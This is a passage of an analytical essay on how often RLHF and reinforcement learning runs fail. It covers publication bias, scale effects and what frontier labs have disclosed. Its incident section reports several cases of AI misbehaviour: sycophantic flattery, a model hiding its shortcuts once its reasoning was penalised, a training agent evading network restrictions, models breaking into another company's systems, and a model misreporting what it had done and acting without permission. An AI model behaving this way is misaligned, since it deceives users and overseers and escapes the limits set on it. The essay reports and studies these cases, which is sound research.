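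A single run is also weak evidence that a change prevents failure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three supervised fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed. Their scores spanned 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any data or recipe change the researchers tested. If reinforcement learning runs vary as much, one run with a fix and one without it could differ by that amount even if the fix does nothing.

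### Runs that nobody published

Everything so far takes the published runs as given. Zhao and colleagues note that failures are among the outcomes people write up least often, and a simple model shows how much that can matter. Let f be the true failure rate and let a failed run be w times as likely to appear in public as a successful one. The failure rate r among published runs is then

$$r = \frac{wf}{wf + (1-f)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{r}{r + w(1-r)}$$

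In an invented example, 100 runs include 30 failures. Researchers publish all 70 successes but only one failure in five, so readers see 76 runs with 6 failures. The failure rate among published runs is about 8%, but the true rate is 30%.

The second formula reverses the calculation but requires w, which nobody seems to have measured for RLHF. A reader can try several values instead. If a collection of published runs has a failure rate of 17%, the true rate is 29% when failures are half as likely as successes to appear, and 50% when they are a fifth as likely. A collection with no failures gives an estimate of zero whatever w is, so the upper limit is more useful. For eight published successes and no failures, that limit is 37% if failures and successes are equally likely to appear, and about 75% if failures are a fifth as likely.

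Some projects don't need this correction. Huang and colleagues published every seed of their final recipe, so w is 1 and the 17% needs no adjustment. Their trial runs used unfinished versions of the code, so including them would change what the rate describes.

Selection can also happen within a single paper. Henderson and colleagues found that some papers reported only their best few runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions that several well-known codebases included a search for the best random seed. If 30% of runs fail and a team launches ten but reports the best five, those five will include a failure less than 5% of the time.

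The best remedy is to sample from a list of runs compiled before anyone looks at the results. Zhao and colleagues recorded 19,650 run identities from public experiment trackers, and someone could draw a random sample from a list like this and check how each run ended. The list would include many runs that never reached a paper, but it covers pretraining and fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and teams with public trackers may differ from other teams. The 100 failed and 200 healthy runs in the researchers' own test can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the researchers chose that ratio.

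### Papers that feature failures

Some papers have the opposite bias because they were written to explain or fix a failure. Tan and colleagues, who studied rewards for stating confidence accurately, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with thirteen reward schemes on four datasets. Ten of the 52 results had accuracy close to zero, an apparent failure rate of 19%. All ten were among the 20 results from the five schemes that, according to the theory, a model could exploit by answering wrongly on purpose. The other eight schemes produced no failures in 32 results. Two of the five exploitable schemes failed on all four datasets, so a different choice of schemes could have given any overall rate from zero to 100%.

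Researchers who propose a more stable algorithm have a similar incentive. Their proposal looks best beside a baseline that collapses, so they have little reason to spend weeks tuning the baseline until it works. Verma points out that the DAPO paper, which proposes a modified version of GRPO, mentions almost in passing that its plain GRPO baseline collapsed. That collapse is evidence about one setup, but a reader who gathered baselines from many such papers would be sampling the setups that most needed a fix.

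Papers that introduce a new model probably leave out failures, and papers about stability probably include too many. We have no reason to expect these biases to cancel, so a combined count would mostly reflect how many papers of each kind the reader happened to find.

### One run or a whole project

A team can usually try again, so a high failure rate per run doesn't necessarily mean that many projects fail. If each run independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that three runs all fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. RLHF is therefore fairly reliable for a team that can afford three runs and can recognize a good policy.

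The calculation is not valid if the failures share a cause, such as a bug or a learning rate that is too high. In Song and colleagues' controlled tests, every run at the higher learning rates collapsed regardless of seed, so a third attempt would have been no more likely to work than the first. The table shows three invented situations in which 30% of all runs fail.

| Cause of the failures | Runs that fail | Teams whose three runs all fail |
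|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 30% | 2.7% |
| A fault that ruins every run for 20% of teams, and a 12.5% chance of failure per run for the others | 30% | 20% |
| A fault that ruins every run for 30% of teams, and no failures for the others | 30% | 30% |

A reader can't tell from a per-run failure rate whether failures are spread evenly across projects or concentrated in a few. That requires results from several runs by each of several teams.

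In practice, teams usually change something after a failed run, as Verma did with each version of the search agent, and the change can rescue a project even when the same problem affected every run. To find out how often the repaired code fails, the team would have to run the final version several more times.

### Checklist for a claim that RLHF runs often or rarely fail

- What counted as a failure, and did the researchers choose that definition before they saw the results?
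- How many runs did they launch? Without that number, a report of failures shows only that failures happen.
- Does the count include trial runs, runs that someone stopped early and runs with no final evaluation?
- How wide is the interval? If there were no failures in 20 or more runs, dividing 3.7 by the number of runs gives a slightly high estimate of the upper limit.
- Do the runs share code, settings, a pretrained model or a reward model? If they do, how many separate projects are there?
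- Did the authors need a success to present or a failure to fix?
- Is the claim about single runs or about whole projects, and could one fault have caused several of the failures?

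## What the frontier labs have disclosed about their own runs

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had training go wrong in ways that became public. The accounts usually cover one incident and omit how many other runs the company launched, so readers can apply little of the checklist to them. They are still the most direct evidence about failures inside frontier labs. In most of these incidents, training kept working technically, and the problem was what the model learned or did.

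### OpenAI's early experiments

The oldest example is from OpenAI in 2019, when a reversed reward sign left a model producing only sexually explicit text. Ziegler and colleagues explain that they had instructed labelers to give such text very low ratings, so reversing the sign gave it the highest rewards.

The bug also reversed the KL penalty, which makes it harder to explain why the text stayed fluent. Reversing both signs in the usual formula, r − β·KL, gives −r + β·KL, which would reward the policy for drifting away from normal English. The KL term must have ended up with its proper sign, perhaps because two reversals cancelled out.

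Labelers apparently saw this text while the researchers slept, but they had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them one, like the cord that Toyota's assembly workers can pull to halt production.

Collecting ratings during training also meant that labeling, reward model training and reinforcement learning ran at the same time, so a bug in any of them broke the whole process. When label quality dropped, the team often found out only after the run had finished. They planned to collect labels in batches instead, and to freeze the reward model while the policy trained.

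The researchers blamed randomness for one policy's poor result. They had trained that policy on the descriptive-writing task, using a reward model that learned from only 2,500 comparisons. The paper's conclusion nevertheless lists 5,000 comparisons as the number that led to good results on this task. If the poor result was just bad luck, 2,500 might have been enough.

The summarization results contain a clearer sign of variation. On 1,024 posts, labelers compared a Reddit policy trained with 60,000 labels to one trained with 30,000. They preferred the 60,000-label policy only 40% of the time, although it easily beat a policy trained with 15,000. The choice of posts adds a standard error of only about 1.5 percentage points, so the difference must have come from something else, such as inconsistent labeling or luck in the training runs. The researchers also warned that the gap between two ways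 of collecting labels might be "largely noise".

OpenAI's next two papers also mention instability, but without a count of the runs it affected.

### Habits that came from the reward

By 2025, OpenAI was describing failures in models already in public use. On April 24 and 25 of that year, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

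OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one. Adding a signal based on user ratings that favors the flattering answer by 0.2 still leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.1. A second change that favors the flattering answer by another 0.2 would be just as harmless by itself. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and reinforcement learning starts to make flattery more common.

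OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy specifically. Although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, the company launched it anyway because a trial with a small number of users had gone well. The measures used in these trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had just added to the reward. The trial was therefore partly measuring what training had optimized, and its results could easily look good even if the answers got worse in other ways. A team that checks its policy against an independent judge has to make sure the judge isn't already part of the reward.

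The update looks like a case of over-optimization, though OpenAI hasn't published its reward curve or KL divergence. Nothing in the company's account suggests that training was unstable. A collapsed model would have done badly on its standard tests of math, coding and chat.

The second case was much less harmful. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. It found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

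OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the source of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins. A "Nerdy" personality that users could choose accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then took tasks from reinforcement learning and compared answers that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

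That reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but the habit spread to other answers. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. For example, if Nerdy answers went from 10 goblin mentions per thousand to 30, ordinary answers might go from 0.1 to 0.3. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers it had used for supervised fine-tuning of GPT-5.5. Some of OpenAI's training examples come from earlier models, so a habit from one model's reinforcement learning can reach the next model before its own begins.

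GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions. The company has since removed the reward and filtered the training data. The evidence for OpenAI's explanation is good, but its account includes no results from a model trained after the fix, which would be the most direct test.

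This case could count as one failure or several, because the same badly designed reward affected several generations of models. Many people wouldn't call it a failure at all, since a single "little goblin" in an answer does no harm.

### Graders that could see the reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. They try not to let it affect the reward, because a model penalized for reasoning that mentions cheating may keep cheating and stop mentioning it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all let the reasoning affect the reward by mistake.

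Google's case has the clearest measurements. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, according to a passage from the full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

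The last two measurements together give a rough idea of the scale. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it did not mention about 11 of them. By the end, it would have taken 126 and not mentioned about 46. Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Yet a team that plotted only the cheating-related words would have seen a steady improvement. The estimate is rough because the 26% counts features of solutions that tend to go with cheating, not confirmed cases.

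Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Few other lab disclosures include such a close comparison. Google's stated policy, which the AI commentator thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

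OpenAI mistakenly let its graders see the reasoning of several recent models, including ones it released, during some of their training. Graders are language models that score other models' answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI discovered the mistake when it built a system to detect it and scanned its earlier runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts. This account comes from *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment of OpenAI's findings by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The review also reports that Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, affecting 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes.

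OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a test of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behavior gave about the same results throughout the affected training. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got a similar result on that test, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed but pointed out that these checks could have missed a small effect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would hide an effect on 1% of scores. Even a very small share of a frontier run can be a lot of training. If the effect appeared in only 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, it would involve 1.5 of every 100,000 attempts overall. (The review gives 1.5 in 10,000, an arithmetic error.) In a run of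 ten trillion tokens, the reviewer's guess at the possible scale, that would be 150 million tokens.

Google's and OpenAI's results don't conflict. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model could avoid it by not writing about them. OpenAI's graders were scoring answers for other purposes, and the reasoning seems to have had little effect on their scores. OpenAI's error was silent, since nobody noticed it during training, but it isn't clear that it did any harm.

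### Runs that a lab rewound, stopped or held back

Anthropic had to go back to an earlier saved version of Mythos and train again from there because of "a rather bad alignment mistake", according to thezvi, who attributes this to the company's own risk report. The remark doesn't include details of the mistake or how much training Anthropic lost.

A run that is rewound to an earlier checkpoint and then succeeds counts as one success in a list of finished models, but as one failure and one success in a list of training attempts. If labs rewind often, the share of their models that turn out badly could be very low even though the share of attempts that go wrong is high.

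OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and neither pause followed a reported collapse. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company behind the TRL library, which led OpenAI to review its training as well. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it improved security and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run was still on hold after that.

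Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a journalist that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did things their developers didn't intend. His remark is about the models' behavior and isn't evidence of whether their training was numerically stable.

Counts of the pauses differ. In August, thezvi listed three: the two-week pause, the pause in the largest run, and some work on a model called Astra that had to wait for more secure systems. None of these is a failed run by itself, since a run that waits three weeks and then finishes normally has only been delayed.

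On September 20, an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have only an offline copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training of its most capable models. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would not resume training the model involved, "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". Training of the other models restarted on October 1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

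This is nearly the opposite of the goblin case, because the reward was right but the behavior was still unacceptable. Reinforcement learning mostly discourages an action after the policy has tried it or something similar, so a penalized action can turn up in a run that is learning normally. One bad attempt does no harm in a summarization experiment, but an attempt that affects a real system outside the lab may be reason enough to stop the run, even if the policy would have learned to avoid the action. The run failed from OpenAI's point of view, but it doesn't fit any of the five outcomes that open projects report.

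In another case, OpenAI finished a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to launch in October 2026, and then decided not to release it. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, and it was less "lazy". But in internal tests it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without the user's permission. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when the task gets difficult. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses a softer description, "holding back models like GPT‑6.1 Astra" when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

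GPT-6.1 Astra could complete more hard tasks than the model it would have replaced, but it was less honest, so whether it counts as a failed run depends on the test. An open project that measured only task performance would have published it as a success.

Google also dropped a model in 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had presented in May and planned to release in June, according to *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, a Czech article from iDNES.cz that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. An analyst estimated that training such a model can cost up to $400 million. The article gives no cause. The training may have failed, or the model may have worked but not well enough to release, so this case shouldn't go into a count of failed runs.

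### Why collapsed runs are missing

None of the incidents since 2025 is a collapse like those in the open experiments. The way these incidents came to light suggests an explanation other than the labs having solved that problem.

| Incident | How it came to light | Evidence about numerical stability |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Use by the public after release | Did well on general tests |
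| Goblins | Complaints from users, then staff | OpenAI contrasts it with bugs that make a training metric spike |
| Reasoning visible to OpenAI's graders | Automatic scan of earlier runs | None reported, but the models were good enough to release |
| Penalty on reasoning at Google | Later analysis of a small run | None reported |
| Network incident in September 2026 | During training | None reported |
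| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests before release | More capable than earlier models |

Several of these problems became public because a model reached users or affected someone else's systems. If a model collapsed during training, the team would soon notice, go back to an earlier version and try again before the collapse affected anyone outside the company. The company would have little reason to announce the failure.

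Suppose a lab launches 100 runs. Fifteen collapse, and the team restarts them within a day. Three more learn a bad habit that the tests miss, and the lab sells one of those three models. The public hears only about that model's failure, although collapses were five times as common as missed bad habits. These numbers are invented, but with any others the public would still hear only about failures in models that were sold.

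There are hints that labs do see more obvious failures. OpenAI compares the goblins with "model bugs that show up through a tanking eval or a spiking training metric" and that point back to a specific change. It evidently knows such bugs well enough to treat them as the usual case. Thezvi writes that OpenAI has had failed training runs and presumes that every other lab has too. Neither gives a number, and Thezvi's claim is a commentator's judgment without examples.

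### No count of runs

None of these accounts gives both the number of runs a lab launched and the number that failed. They do give many percentages, some of which could be mistaken for failure rates. Anthropic's 8% is a share of the episodes within its runs, and the mistake affected all three models that Redwood Research names. OpenAI's 1.5% is a share of one model's attempts. Neither figure can be compared with the two failures in twelve summarization runs.

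OpenAI's account of the sycophancy problem comes closest to giving a total. By May 2025, the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update is one of the five, OpenAI withdrew 20% of them, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 72%. This rate covers only released updates. Each update combines many smaller changes that OpenAI first tests separately, and the company doesn't report how many of those tests went badly.

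Secrecy about the scale of training probably explains part of the gap. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI left out how much reinforcement learning it does because that information is commercially sensitive, although this was the most important missing fact for judging the grading mistake. A list of every run, with its size and outcome, would give competitors much the same information. A lab could publish the percentage of runs it abandoned or rewound without revealing their size, but readers would still need the number of runs to calculate an interval around that percentage.

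## Judging whether open results apply to frontier labs

Without such numbers, anyone estimating a frontier lab's failure rate has to start from open results and adjust for the differences. The failure rate here is the share of launched runs that go wrong, including those a team later rescues.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) provides the best public evidence on what changes with scale. The project, based largely at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It trained models mostly on math problems, with a program checking the answers, so its results are better evidence about unstable training than about over-optimization of a learned reward model.

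### Model size

Larger models trained more steadily in that study. Much of the instability came from unfinished answers that had hit the length limit. The update excludes these answers, so if 15% of a batch of 768 hit the limit, only about 650 are left. When the share of unfinished answers reached 10–15%, training usually deteriorated and didn't recover without intervention. With the team's best recipe, that share stayed below 5% for most of training in an 8-billion-parameter model, and below 2% throughout in the much larger Llama 4 Scout.

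Results also varied less between seeds in larger models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code. With three seeds per setting, the standard deviation of the final score was at most about half a percentage point at 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1 point at 7 billion. None of these runs was reported to have collapsed, so they show ordinary variation but provide little evidence about failure.

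In other experiments, though, the larger models had more problems. PyTorch's version of Adam caused larger spikes in GPT-2 XL than in the smaller GPT-2, and an extra training objective that was harmless in Wang's 4B agents ruined some of the 8B ones.

Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which small reproductions usually lack. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Suppose the router scores two experts 0.5001 and 0.5000 and can pick only one. A rounding difference can reverse their order, so the program that writes answers and the program that trains on them send the same token through different experts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the mismatch in such models is far larger for a few tokens than for the rest.

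The mismatch doesn't always do damage. *Relax* (2026) describes a training system that records the router's choices and reuses them during the update. This cut the mismatch by about 38% in a 30B model, but the reward changed in the same way during training with or without the fix. Larger models therefore have some failures less often and others more often, with moderate evidence for both.

### Reward models, data and staff

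Better reward models should lower the failure rate, and the evidence is fairly strong. The two over-optimized summarization policies had the weakest reward models, and in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models allowed more training before answers got worse. A better SFT model probably helps too, but the evidence is weaker because most of it is about the final policy's quality rather than how often runs fail. Outsiders don't know how accurate the labs' current reward models are.

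Collecting new human comparisons during training lets a team correct the reward model as the policy starts writing new kinds of text. Labelers preferred OpenAI's early summarizers trained this way, which is moderate evidence that they were less over-optimized. But collecting comparisons during training also gives a run more ways to fail, as OpenAI found in 2019.

Experience probably also lowers the failure rate, but nobody has measured by how much. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, recalls that the first language model project required significant new infrastructure and that a follow-up polished the method until it seemed ready for products. A team with that experience won't repeat every early mistake. But Christiano's schedules for the work were about 2.5 times too optimistic, and the team that reversed the sign of its reward was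 at OpenAI.

### Tuning budgets and trial runs

The starting recipe in Khatri and colleagues' study became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, or less than two days on the 80 graphics cards they used. Single changes, such as calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, kept it stable for 5,000 to 7,000 GPU-hours. A recipe combining the best changes stayed stable for 100,000. This is strong evidence that a large tuning budget makes a lab's final runs more reliable.

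Tuning can, however, raise the share of all launched runs that fail. Suppose a lab launches 40 short trials, of which 15 fail, and then two full runs that both succeed. Its failure rate across all 42 runs is 36%.

Small trials are good at predicting how well a stable recipe will perform. Khatri and colleagues fitted each run's score on new problems with

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

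where C is the number of GPU-hours, R₀ the starting score and A the eventual ceiling. Half of the gain has arrived by C_mid, and B sets how steep the curve is. They could fit this to the first half of a run and predict the second half closely.

Their numbers also show why a short trial needs such a curve. By 4,000 GPU-hours, the fitted curve for batches of 512 answers has reached 65% of its eventual gain, while the curve for batches of 2,048 has reached only 15%. Someone comparing scores at that point would pick the smaller batch, although the larger one has the higher ceiling (0.645 against 0.605).

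The formula has no term for collapse. A recipe that breaks down at 6,000 GPU-hours, as the study's version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe did, can look fine in a trial of 4,000. Song and colleagues instead recommend letting several trials collapse, using them to estimate the safe learning rate and delay, and then testing the chosen settings over the full planned length. Overall, there is good evidence that trial runs reduce early failures in full runs, but little evidence that they reduce late ones.

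A trial can also use a cut-down copy of the large model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues at Huawei and Nanjing University made such copies by removing most of a model's experts (*MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis in LLM RL*, 2026). One training step of DeepSeek-V3.2 took 50 minutes on 512 Huawei processors. A step of a copy with 16 of the 256 experts per layer took 12 minutes on 64, about a thirty-third of the processor time.

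### Private code and monitoring

Private code could make failed runs more or less common, and there is almost no evidence on which is true. A lab can employ engineers to test its software, but it has fewer outside users who might notice a bug. Wang and colleagues list the faults they encountered in large-scale training on Huawei's hardware, including errors in copying weights between programs, differences in numerical precision and badly chosen KL settings. Users report the same kinds of fault in open issue trackers. The list has no counts, so it shows that a large company can have these problems but not how often they occur.

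Monitoring mainly changes what happens after a run goes wrong. In *Lecture 4*, Lambert suggests that a KL divergence rising gradually to between 2 and 5 is healthy and one above 10 is a warning. The two failed summarization policies ended at about 50 and 85, so an alarm at 10 would have gone off well before training ended. Stopping every run at 10 might also have ended some good ones, because the right threshold depends on the model and task.

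Some warnings come early enough to be useful. Wang's rule for the household agents flagged all three collapses in a test set 13 to 73 steps before they happened, with at most one false alarm among eleven healthy runs. The team would still need a checkpoint from before the decline, because none of Wang's interventions rescued an agent that had fully collapsed.

Other failures are harder to detect early. Song and colleagues measured how closely each gradient's direction matched that of the previous one. Near the stability threshold, this measure looked normal until shortly before the reward fell. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026), which deals mainly with pretraining, also warns that a fault can build up while the loss still looks normal.

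Moderate evidence therefore suggests that monitoring and restarts lower the share of finished models that are bad. They do less to reduce the share of runs that go wrong, and a lab that watches its runs closely may record more failures than a team that checks only the final model.

### Newer algorithms and longer runs

Training runs with newer algorithms fail less often than the PPO runs of 2023, and several controlled comparisons support this. Frontier labs probably have a much smaller advantage over today's open projects, which can use the same published methods. New training goals can also bring new failures. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tried to make reasoning models more concise by penalizing long wrong answers. Training collapsed at all three penalty strengths, and one run without the penalty collapsed too.

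Longer runs fail more often because slow problems have more time to appear. If a run had an independent 1% chance of failing in every 1,000 GPU-hours, 3.5% of runs would fail within 3,500 GPU-hours and 63% within 100,000. The real risk isn't constant, but both Khatri's and Song's teams saw runs that looked healthy at first and failed later. Frontier runs are long. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, and OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

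The evidence on harder tasks is weaker. When Verma tried to train a 14B model to fix bugs in whole software repositories, training collapsed. Later versions were stable, but the model didn't learn. The task was too hard for that model, so a frontier model might not have had the same trouble.

### Three ways to read the open record

One argument that open failures overstate the frontier rate is that most have causes that money and time can remove. A lab can replace a weak reward model, fix the padding and search for a better learning rate. Christiano, who comes closest to this position, writes that people can implement complex things in small steps and that almost all the difficulties improve with feedback from experiments, but gives no view on failure rates. The best evidence for the argument is the tuned recipe from Khatri and colleagues. Three independent runs reached almost the same ceiling,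 and the longest run lasted nearly 30 times as long as the original recipe stayed stable. However, three successes are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 71%, and the team chose this recipe because its parts had proved stable.

A pessimist would reply that labs use better methods to attempt more ambitious runs. They train larger models for longer, often with several rewards and with tools that let the model act on other systems. Each of these adds a way for a run to fail, and open summarization projects had none of them. The argument is stronger if unwanted behavior counts as failure, because a model that only writes summaries can't break out of a test network.

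No lab has published evidence that its failure rate is higher for these reasons. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) offers some support by claiming that top-performing models are often exceptionally fragile. In one experiment, a single jump in the learning rate permanently ruined a simulated robot trained with PPO, while two other algorithms that had been doing about as well kept learning. This shows that fragility depends on the algorithm, but not that better models are more fragile.

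The remaining position is that the percentages can't be compared and only the causes of failure carry over. Wang and colleagues at Huawei take a similar approach in their tests, counting a fault as reproduced if the small and large models go wrong in the same way and direction, even if the numbers differ. Song and colleagues' results also fit this position, since collapse followed the same pattern in the Llama and Qwen models but at different times.

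The effects of model size are a good test of all three readings. The Adam problem was worse in the larger model, which fits the pessimistic reading, but the over-optimized summarizers were the smallest, which fits the optimistic one. Both results make sense if size matters through specific causes, perhaps smaller gradients in the first case and weaker reward models in the second. Any single correction for size would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

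The view that only the causes of failure carry over to frontier labs therefore has the most support. Open failure rates are still useful, because a lab that ran the same recipe with the same data would have good reason to expect a similar rate. But outsiders don't know how much a frontier lab's recipe differs from the open ones.

### How wide the answer becomes

As an invented example, suppose 20% of comparable open runs fail. The odds of failure, which are the chance of failure divided by the chance of success, are then 0.25. It is easiest to adjust the odds because the adjusted failure rate then always stays between 0% and 100%.

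| Difference | Multiply the odds by (invented range) |
|---|---|
| Better reward models and fresher data | 0.25 to 1 |
| More tuning, trial runs and experience | 0.25 to 1 |
| Larger models with many experts | 0.5 to 2 |
| Longer runs on harder tasks | 1 to 8 |

If every adjustment takes its lowest value, the odds of failure fall to 0.25 × 0.03125, or about 0.008, a failure rate of 0.8%. If every adjustment takes its highest value, the odds rise to 0.25 × 16 = 4, or 80%. Using the geometric mean of each range gives a rate of 15%.

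The starting rate is also uncertain, and changing it widens the range further.

| Open failure rate | All adjustments lowest | All in the middle | All highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 4% | 46% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 15% | 80% |
| 50% | 3% | 41% | 94% |

The four adjustments are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they are independent, and each range covers 95% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for a 20% starting rate narrows to 3–46%. Learning the exact effect of longer runs would only narrow it to 5–37%, because the other three adjustments would still be uncertain. Other plausible ranges could easily move the middle estimate above or below 20%, so this method can't settle whether labs fail more or less often than open projects.

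### What carries over

Evidence that a particular error can cause a particular collapse transfers well to a frontier lab if the lab's software can contain that error. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding faults to a 30B model and to a smaller copy that kept 48 of the 128 experts in each layer. In one test, they reduced the precision of a number used to calculate probabilities as the model wrote answers. In both models, the gap between the two programs' probabilities shifted and KL divergence rose, but by different amounts.

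In their other test, they switched off updates to the policy, and the reward improved less in both models. This is weak evidence that the models are similar, since hardly any model would learn if its weights never changed.

A small model can also fail for reasons that don't apply to a large one. The team couldn't stably train a smaller copy made by merging experts instead of removing them. Even the better copy, made by removing experts, solved only 48% of grade-school math problems, compared with 93.5% for the original. So an error found in a small open run is a good reason for a lab to check its own code, but a collapse without a known cause may be specific to the small model.

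Open evidence that a method can work applies partly to frontier labs. Outsiders have trained good policies with PPO at several sizes, so a lab with more data and staff can probably do so too. The same settings are less certain to work in a much longer run. An open failure is weaker evidence about what a lab can do, because some methods only start working with stronger models. For example, Christiano expected debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, to give interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

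Failure rates from open reproductions hardly apply to frontier labs. A result such as "two of four 1B policies failed" depends on the reward models, learning rate, length of training and definition of failure, and a frontier lab would probably change all of them.

### Records that would give a direct estimate

A lab could replace this guesswork with a log that lists every reinforcement learning run at launch, before anyone knows the result. Each entry would need:

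- the purpose of the run, so that readers can separate quick trials from full runs
- the algorithm, the type of reward, and rough bands for model size and planned length
- a link to any earlier run with the same code, reward model or starting checkpoint
- every restart, rewind and change of settings, with the reason
- the final outcome, including results from a judge that wasn't part of the reward

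The lab would also have to define each kind of failure in advance. For reasoning models, for example, *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* counts a run as collapsed if, on one math benchmark, its answers average fewer than 500 tokens and its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps in a row. But the 5% could be relative or in percentage points, so if accuracy peaked at 80%, the threshold could be 76% or 75%. The lab would need to settle such details for its log, including how to classify a run that someone stops after 150 bad steps.

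A lab could keep such a log without revealing sensitive details early. It could publish a hash of each entry at launch and reveal the entries a year later, when the details are less sensitive. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but it changes if the text does. In a study of household agents that compared 74 planned training setups, Wang put a hash of the study's predictions in a public file before the runs finished. An outside auditor would have to compare the lab's log with its computing records, because hashes can't show whether the lab left some runs out.

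If the true failure rate is 20%, the log would need about 250 independent runs to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, and more if many runs share the same code or reward model. A lab may launch that many small trials but far fewer full-size runs, so the estimate for full-size runs would be rough.

A cheaper experiment would measure some of the differences directly. A lab could run the open 1B summarization recipe in its own software with 20 new seeds, then repeat the runs with a better reward model. Comparing the results with 20 new runs in the open code would show how much each change affects the failure rate, without revealing anything about the lab's latest models.
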